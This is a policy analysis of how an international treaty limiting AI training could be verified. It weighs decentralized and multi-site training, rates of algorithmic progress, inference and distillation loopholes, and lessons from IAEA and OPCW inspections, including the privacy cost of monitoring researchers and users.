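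Google wants low-communication training mainly so that hardware failures don't stop its own giant runs. Big companies will therefore probably keep improving the technique even if every volunteer project fails. If a treaty left those companies free to train, its enforcers could not assume that the technique would stop improving.

### One company with several campuses

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates confuse a company that coordinates several distant clusters with a community that pools its hardware over the internet and has nobody in overall charge. The technical advances are the same, but inspectors would face very different problems.

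Developers already link data-center campuses routinely. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, though the developers have not published the distances. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply. In a separate comparison, models trained with the paper's method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

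Companies spread training across sites because they have trouble getting enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme example, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would sit near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber would connect them. The network could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

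This plan doesn't need DiLoCo. The sites would compute for about five seconds per step and then exchange full gradients in under a quarter of a second, which would lengthen the run by five days at most. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Such a run would be easy to find. Even the smallest site would draw about three times as much power as the type of data center that trained GPT-4. Each fiber link would need about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, and the builders would have to dig trenches along highways and get permits in several states. Inspectors would have more places to visit, but these would still be large industrial sites.

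The rules would need careful wording, however. The threshold for clusters in Biden's executive order applied to chips in a single data center, so a company could have stayed under it at each of several linked sites. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting chips as one set if they work together on one task. To apply that definition, inspectors would need additional company records showing which sites share a job, but no information about the public. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity.

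### Runs over the internet

Critics have the second situation in mind. Several startups train models on hardware that other people contribute, partly to end the big companies' control of AI. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the field by 2025.

The size of a training run is approximately 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model performs about two operations per weight to process each token, and the computer needs about four more to work out the corrections. Applied to the main published runs, the formula gives:

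| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Open to anyone | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 clusters, 112 H100s | No | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | No | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | Yes | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines | Yes | 2.6 × 10^22 |

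Epoch's figures imply that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which made it the largest known run in 2025. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of that, which matches the 0.1% Alexander cited in defense of Plan A. GPT-4 used about 42 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The leading models of 2026 have probably used more than Grok 4, so the gap between them and Covenant-72B may be even wider.

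Covenant-72B is still an impressive result. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took only 70 seconds to exchange updates over connections with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, each exchange took more than eight minutes. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the first Consilience model scored 24.2%, about the score expected from guessing.

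The comparison makes Covenant-72B look somewhat better than it is, because Llama 2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues also caution that the models learned from different data. Internet training had produced a decent model by the standards of three years earlier, but after further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for another chatbot of similar size trained on a conventional cluster.

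Each of Covenant's participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so hobbyists with gaming computers could not take part. Eight B200s have roughly the computing power of 18 H100s, and the MIRI draft would already have required them to be in a declared facility. A register of AI chips would have covered the whole run, which a list of very large buildings might have missed entirely.

Pluralis-8B comes closer to what critics fear, because most of its contributors used consumer graphics chips. Its developers split the model into seven stages, so that each machine held only a part, and they compressed the data sent between machines about a hundredfold. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency at 63% of a conventional H100 cluster's.

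But the run used only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days, about what 20 H100s would do at 40% utilization. To match Grok 4's training compute in the same time, the project would have needed more than six million contributed machines of the same kind. This is good evidence for the defenders, since it suggests that a frontier run in private homes is far off even though the method works.

Post-training may be easier to distribute across sites than training from scratch. In one common form, the model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and developers adjust the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication. In 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines to post-train an existing model of 32 billion weights this way. Kryś and colleagues mention a later test in which the resulting model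 seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, perhaps for reasons unrelated to distributing the work. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

All these projects were public. A run open to strangers has to advertise, and an inspector could join as easily as anyone else. The open runs also had points of control. Pluralis operated the program that admitted new machines, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through a storage service from Cloudflare, an American company. The published runs show what scattered hardware can do without establishing that anyone could assemble it in secret.

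### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit training across many sites soon. It calculates that stronger compression would have let a project like INTELLECT-1 train with about 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that exchanging data while training continues could add another factor of four. Together these would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the compute used for GPT-4. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale.

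Spreading a run over many sites also wastes compute. In one set of experiments, moving from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a conventional run to reach the same quality. Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, but it means that a run of a given size would probably produce a weaker model if it were spread over many sites than if it were done at one.

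Luo and colleagues, most of them at American universities, are more cautious about the engineering. Their sites have different chips, incompatible software and firewalls that block incoming connections, and the researchers consider these problems unsolved at the scale they hope to reach. Their test models had at most about a billion weights.

The scarcer resource is probably hardware. Epoch compares AI training with two earlier projects that pooled computers:

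- Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' machines, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is a different kind of work, so the figure does not translate directly.
- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion worth of equipment and buildings. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, which could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

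Folding@home relied on goodwill, whereas Bitcoin and Covenant's project pay their participants. The Bitcoin comparison is also weaker evidence about hidden hardware than it may seem, because Epoch bases its estimate of the network's value on a commercial mining company's costs. An AI network organized like commercial mining could consist largely of industrial sites that inspectors would notice.

Epoch concludes from these cases that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. Decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch doubts that the projects can gather enough hardware and does not expect them to catch up this decade.

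Recent growth looks slower than twentyfold a year. The reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B appeared 15 months apart, and the second run was eight times the size of the first, or about fivefold growth a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate decentralized training would not gain on the frontier.

For a treaty with a fixed limit, the absolute size of these runs matters more than their distance from the frontier. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal would ban runs above 10^25, and two would ban runs above 10^27. Covenant-72B is below all four limits, but it used almost half the compute that the MIRI draft allows.

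| Limit on training runs | Passed at 20-fold growth a year | Passed at 5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |

The dates are simple extrapolations from Covenant-72B, and the first row may already be wrong, since none of the published runs above has passed 10^24 FLOP. The dates also assume that nobody interferes, but a treaty would presumably shut down the public projects, leaving only participants willing to break the law. Still, internet training could threaten the lower limits within a year or two, while a limit of 10^27 FLOP looks safe for longer.

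### What scattered hardware means for inspectors

Kryś and colleagues worry most about three effects. Powerful models could spread to more people. A developer could also split a large run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job above the threshold, which the researchers call compute structuring. And officials might have nothing to switch off if a network has no central operator, although the researchers say no training project had become fully decentralized by 2025. They found that work on customer checks and cloud workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with compute structuring.

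Existing tools for recognizing training jobs work best inside one company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their training runs, and it becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Billing records have a similar weakness, because each provider has records only of its own customers. If providers had to pool their records on large customers, inspectors could look for runs split among them without examining the records of people who rent a chip or two.

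Even so, Kryś and colleagues do not think low-communication training makes control of compute obsolete. It changes how developers can connect their chips but does not reduce the number they need, and a run spread across many sites may need more because it is less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful and the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt the same methods.

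*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether small clusters could manage a frontier-scale run and how well countermeasures would work. It notes that earlier research on low-communication methods had addressed neither question. Judging by the published runs, the assumption that checking large sites is enough is already doubtful for a limit near 10^24 FLOP, but for now it is reasonable for frontier runs.

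How governments respond would determine whether this becomes a surveillance problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several measures in case dangerous models can one day be trained on clusters too small to require monitoring. A treaty could limit the memory of such clusters. This would restrict hardware without collecting information on anyone, but it would be less effective against designs like Agora's, in which no machine holds the whole model. A treaty could also lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but the paper concedes that chip tracking would then be harder and more intrusive.

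The paper also mentions that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or that intelligence agencies could search for such runs directly. To find an unusual pattern, a provider would have to examine the traffic of its other customers, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with AI. This would be mass surveillance even if the provider recorded only volumes and destinations, and according to the paper it would probably not work against a competent adversary. The critics of 2023 were right that distributed training creates pressure for more invasive enforcement.

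Baker and his colleagues suggest resisting that pressure by accounting for chips instead of buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* measures a cluster by its total computing power, so several thousand advanced chips count as one large cluster even when they are spread across many sites. One of the inspectors' tasks is to confirm that nobody has a large, scattered collection of chips. A chain of custody that starts at the factory does not depend on where the chips end up, though it does little about chips sold before it began. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could also help. Dispersal may even make whistleblowers more useful, because a secret project with many sites probably needs more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

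This reply is convincing when a government or company secretly tries to train a frontier model. It fits volunteer networks less well, because Baker and his colleagues count chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. It also covers only clusters of thousands of chips or more, while Covenant-72B used only about 135 chips at a time. A treaty with the MIRI limit would therefore have to track individual servers, which is far more than Baker and his colleagues propose to verify.

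## Estimates of how fast the required compute is falling

Even a treaty that tracked every server would be harder to enforce if better methods let one server do the work that now takes a hundred. Such improvements are called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually express them as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. At 3x a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

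OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses comparisons of this kind to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. One is to pick a test score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute falls over time. The other is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and release date to a large set of models. Both methods require data on how much compute went into each model, which companies often keep secret, and a test that stays informative for years, which few do.

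Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues. The paper found that the required compute halved about every eight months, or fell by roughly 3x a year. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, used newer models and a common scale for many tests.

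The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). He fitted trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025 and included gains from post-training.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted equation | 6x | 2x–50x |
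| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, individual models | 10x | 2x–400x |
| MIRI, median and weighted average of the lines | 16x and 60x | – |
| MIRI, overall expectation for the next year | 20x | 2x–200x |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly somebody can repeat what a leading developer has already done. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates close to the oldest one, including a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

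The remaining variation in the estimates is mostly noise. One of Scher's trend lines implied that the required compute fell about 30,000x a year, while the line for the next capability level implied 2x. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher removed two such models, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune new models to do well on tests.

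The statistical estimates have problems too. Ho's equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Another researcher calculated that the true rate might be up to nine times slower for this reason. Ho still gives a best guess of 10x, but warns that it might change from one day to the next.

A treaty's designers should not rely on any single figure in the table. But even Scher's critic thought 3x was too low for catch-up, which is the rate that matters if inspectors want to keep an existing capability away from people with small clusters.

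### Sixteen chips after four years

If the required compute falls by a factor r each year, the time a given cluster needs falls at the same rate:

time after t years = time today / r^t

Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model as methods improve.

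| Yearly fall in compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.5 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 3x | 20 months | 7 months | 22 days |
| 6x | 10 months | 50 days | 34 hours |
| 10x | 6 months | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 20x | 3 months | 5 days | 16 minutes |

The shortest times are hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the highest rates could hold for four years at the same level of capability. Even the slower rates are troubling. If the required compute falls 3x a year, then after four years two servers could finish in a month a job that would have taken them five years.

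MIRI draws the same conclusion about its own treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It uses the figure of 3x a year and notes that the size of cluster inspectors must watch would shrink just as fast. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would fall below a single chip in three years. MIRI writes that any "non-draconian verification regime" could survive only a few years of this decline, because eventually "widespread consumer computers would become dangerous".

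Matthew Barnett made a similar argument against a long pause in 2023, but here it comes from people who want one. They add that progress can arrive in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of the next such change.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the MIRI limit. The critic expected that within a year somebody would match its test score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the limit, and Scher also thought this quite likely. Developers might therefore have been able to reach that level of performance before the end of 2026 without violating a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP that took effect in late 2025.

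### Fixed limits and moving limits

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Ansari, some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because the largest training runs keep growing. Others call it obsolete because developers can now build strong reasoning models with a fraction of the compute their predecessors took, which is an argument for lowering it. The threshold would have to rise to keep targeting the leading developers and fall to keep targeting a particular level of capability, so no single number can do both for long.

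Suppose two treaties both start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which about 8,000 H100s can perform in a year. The first treaty sets a fixed limit on capability, at the level such a run produces today. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required threefold each year, its threshold would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years, which 100 H100s could perform in a year. The second treaty limits the largest runs, and its threshold moves with them. If those runs kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP over the same four years, which 5 million H100s would need a year to perform. The stock of chips projected for the end of 2026 could fill 500,000 clusters of the smaller size but only ten of the larger.

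*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains why a moving limit might be enough. Better methods help everyone, so whoever has the most compute will probably still have the most capable models. A treaty concerned only with the highest capabilities at any given time can therefore focus on the few actors with the most compute. The authors think that, in favorable conditions, inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers, but they consider it more likely that inspectors will have to cover much more over time. They also warn that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe on privacy.

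A moving limit lets older capabilities spread. Epoch AI points out that if software keeps improving severalfold each year, soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will be able to train such models themselves. Supporters of a moving limit have to hope that defenses will improve in the meantime, with help from stronger frontier models. MIRI rejects that hope because some weapons may be much cheaper to use than to defend against.

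MIRI could not adopt a moving limit in any case, because the largest permitted run can keep growing only if the treaty allows the frontier to advance, which a halt is meant to prevent. Agreements to slow development or to give notice of large runs could use a moving limit.

A fixed limit can still be workable for a while, and its likely life is easy to estimate. If G is the number of years an unmonitored cluster would need for the forbidden run today, the time until the cluster can do it in one year is:

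years of margin = log G / log r

For 16 H100s (two servers) and a run of 10^24 FLOP, G is 5, and the margin is about 18 months if the required compute falls 3x a year, or eight months if it falls 10x. For a run the size of Grok 4's, G is about 2,500, and the margin is seven years at 3x or just over three at 10x. A treaty that barred only capabilities beyond the 2025 frontier could therefore leave owners of two servers alone for several years. The margin is much shorter if governments want to roll capabilities back or decide that smaller models are already too dangerous.

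### Restricting research to slow the drift

MIRI proposes to address the shrinking threshold with the ban on certain AI research described earlier. *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, says governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than "a few months".

The ban could greatly slow the fall in required compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment to cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the fall that takes four years at 3x would take at least forty. But halving the number of researchers need not halve the rate of discovery, and those who continued might include well-funded secret state programs.

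Finding the remaining researchers would be difficult because they need so little hardware. Earlier work that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. That amount of compute is a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

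Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people. Scher lists 28 measures that might help verify a research ban. For organizations and researchers considered high-risk, they include monitoring software on work devices and offices where personal phones and computers are banned. Intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of known researchers and interview people close to them. Scher also suggests lie detector tests, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

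Some of the other measures would resemble facility inspection. An automated reviewer could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden methods. Inspectors could also check training jobs in monitored data centers for unfamiliar algorithms, to prevent anyone from using a secret discovery on the largest clusters. This second check is useful only while dangerous training needs those clusters, so it would not help once the training fits on 16 unmonitored chips, which is the situation the ban is supposed to prevent.

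The measure closest to mass surveillance is a search by intelligence agencies for researchers nobody yet suspects. The experiments leave so little physical trace that the agencies would rely mainly on informants and intercepted communications, and they would have to decide whose messages to search before they had a suspect. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best tools against secret projects, but warns that, without safeguards, governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or excessive surveillance. MIRI's research ban requires inspectors to monitor some people from the start, though it makes it less likely that they will eventually have to monitor home computers.

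### Whether the trend would continue under a treaty

All these estimates come from a period of free research, when companies trained ever larger models and thousands of people published their methods. Those conditions may account for some of the measured progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports experiments comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for language. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6x less compute at 10^15 FLOP to 26x less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000x, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues think ten years of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the gain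 from better hardware.

If this is right, developers got much of their yearly improvement by making their runs bigger, and a treaty that stopped this growth would also stop some of the improvement. Developers also need large experiments to find out which ideas are worth keeping. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. Under a treaty, these large experiments would be illegal or closely watched.

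Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so their figure for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across a factor of 100,000. They also did not test the effect of better training data, which Ho suspects is behind most recent progress. Even after four years of progress at their rate, which works out to 2.23x a year, the 16 chips could finish in about ten weeks, so the argument about scale delays the problem but does not remove it.

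Dependence on stronger models may limit progress more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. If a treaty took effect before anyone had built a dangerous model, evaders would have none to learn from, and the catch-up rates of 16x or 60x would probably be too high for them. They could still learn from the existing models that the MIRI draft allows people to keep running. A treaty can therefore slow the spread of capabilities nobody has reached yet much more easily than the spread of those already available.

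### Reinforcement learning and inference

Limits on training compute work best when most of a model's ability comes from one long pre-training run. Developers now get more of that ability from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error post-training that Prime Intellect spread over hundreds of machines, and from inference, the computing done when people use the model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first of these models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

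A developer can stay under a training limit and still produce a stronger model than the limit was meant to allow. Ansari describes several ways to do this. A company could use more compute on each answer, or generate many answers and keep the best. It could fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. It could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and distill it into a product below the threshold. A treaty can restrict some of these methods, as the MIRI draft does with its separate limit on post-training, but a limit on training does not cover compute used after the model is finished.

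Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognize, because a model's practice attempts at problems involve the same kind of computation as answering users' questions. A treaty would have to specify whether those attempts count toward the limit. Inspectors also could not rely entirely on slow network cables to prevent the attempts.

The shift to inference does help inspectors in one way. *The Closing Window* notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it can think for a very long time, its users may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Owners of 16 chips might be able to run the model but get too little work out of it to do serious harm. This is more reassuring about automated AI research, which takes a great many hours, than about weapons, where a few good answers may be enough.

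If inference became the danger, it would be hard for a treaty to avoid monitoring users' requests, which the MIRI draft leaves out. Scher's list includes software that would screen all prompts, outputs and tool use on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. He thinks companies could easily add this research to what they already screen for, but would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything. Even if the software passed only suspicious cases to a human, it would scan every user's requests, which is mass surveillance.

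Allowing chips to run only approved models would be less intrusive, because inspectors would check which model was running and not what people asked it. But nobody can yet reliably show that a model cannot do forbidden research, and the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. Either method would also have to cover small clusters, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Governments can avoid monitoring users if they act before a dangerous model exists. If they act afterward, they will have to monitor every machine able to run it or accept that some people will use it unobserved.

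## The record of nuclear and chemical inspections

International inspectors have visited nuclear sites since the 1960s and chemical plants since 1997. Governments have cheated on both sets of rules. These cases offer some evidence of what happens when facility inspections fail, and of whether inspectors then start to monitor people.

### Two inspectorates in numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The checks took place at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي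 للعالم*. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* puts the agency's staff at about 2,500, many of whom work on nuclear power, medicine or safety and don't carry out inspections.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons outright. It finished overseeing the destruction of 72,304 tons of declared chemical weapons in 2023 and had made 4,891 inspections of ordinary industry by August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Its member states approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025).

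| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | More than 1,400 | Roughly 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection |
| Inspections a year | Nearly 3,000 | 210 of industry in 2026, 241 in 2027 |
| Staff | About 2,500 for all purposes | About 100 inspectors |
| Budget | More than €150 million a year for inspections and related work | €82.9 million in 2026, of which €33.2 million for verification |

An AI inspectorate that visited a hundred large data centers every month would make 1,200 visits a year, less than half the IAEA's total. Dividing the OPCW's whole verification budget by its number of industrial inspections gives about €158,000 per visit, though the real cost is lower because the budget also pays for checks on weapons sites. At that price, 1,200 visits would cost €190 million a year, roughly as much as 6,000 or 7,000 H100s. But inspecting 20,000 small clusters once a year would require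 almost seven times as many visits as the IAEA makes.

The OPCW's industrial inspections have become rarer. India (2025) complained that the organization made 241 a year before the Covid pandemic and planned only 210 for 2026. According to the budget decision, 32 member states are behind with their contributions. Even at the old rate, inspectors would visit the average plant about once in twenty years, though they visit plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals more often.

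### What happens on a visit

Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. The operator reports how much uranium and plutonium the site holds. Inspectors compare the report with the site's own records, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and measure radiation to confirm what is inside. Then they work out whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

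Between visits, cameras record movements of material, and numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a laboratory can detect microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the material is gone. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, an average of just under five days per check.

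Accounting for nuclear material is less reliable at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A big plant that reprocesses spent fuel can handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or enough for about ten bombs. Estimating a data center's total computation from power readings has the same weakness. At the largest reprocessing plants, the IAEA responds by adding instruments and keeping inspectors on site. This places a greater burden on the operator but does not affect anyone outside the plant.

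Chemical inspectors check whether a plant makes what its owner says it makes. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, from those with little or no peaceful use to those that industry produces in bulk. According to guidance from Britain's energy department, DESNZ, companies using certain chemicals submit detailed declarations each year, which OPCW inspectors check on site. For most plants, inspectors give five days' notice and may stay no more than 24 hours. They tour the equipment, read production records and look for signs of banned chemicals.

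Inspectors who analyze a sample can run the instrument in a "blinded" mode that shows only chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides the rest of the plant's chemistry. This mode is very close to the filterability that War on the Rocks calls for in AI monitors. It works because the OPCW has a library of molecules to match against the sample, but nobody yet has anything comparable for the code of a training run.

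### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq's nuclear program is the best test of whether inspection regimes expand after they fail. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and found Iraq's declared nuclear material in order. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, in other buildings on the same site and at plants the IAEA had never heard of. Under their standard agreement, the inspectors went to agreed points where Iraq had declared material. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a secret program.

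The program came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, after which the UN Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. A defector had described the enrichment equipment, and that June an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any normal treaty grants, and the United States abused those powers. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had for years eavesdropped on Iraqi military communications, using equipment hidden within the UN team that inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The targets were soldiers and officials, not the Iraqi public, but critics of AI treaties can fairly cite the case as an example of one government using an inspection regime for another purpose.

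For everyone else the response was milder. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign. It widened the inspectors' view in several directions:

- States report on uranium mines, on factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and on exports of that equipment.
- They describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material.
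- They report nuclear fuel research even if it uses no nuclear material. If the research is private and concerns enrichment or reprocessing, they must make every reasonable effort to find out about it.
- Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take samples to look for traces of secret work.

The protocol forbids the agency from verifying the new information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason for most of the extra visits. It also lets the host protect commercial and military secrets, and it does not provide for tracking scientists outside work or reading private messages.

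The critics are therefore right that a failure to detect cheating led to wider powers, including reporting on research. But the new powers covered an industry and its laboratories, and the process took six years. A similar expansion for AI would probably extend a treaty that began with data centers to chip factories, makers of networking equipment and corporate research programs. The MIRI draft, which would let officials monitor researchers' jobs and whereabouts, goes further than the IAEA did even after Iraq.

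Acceptance has also been slow. In 2025, almost thirty years after the Additional Protocol was approved, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force. According to elbalad.news, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of those 138 states, which is fewer than half of the 182. For the other 63, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still assessing whether any undeclared material existed.

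States can also withdraw access. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Both cases left other governments more dependent on satellites and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that refusing to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. If it does, other states have less need to search the country, but they still have to decide how to respond.

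### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has always included a way to inspect hidden sites. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and until then they can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

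Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. These protections make sense for a chemical plant, where the evidence is in pipes and tanks. At a data center, a host allowed to switch off the computers could hide almost everything except the number of chips.

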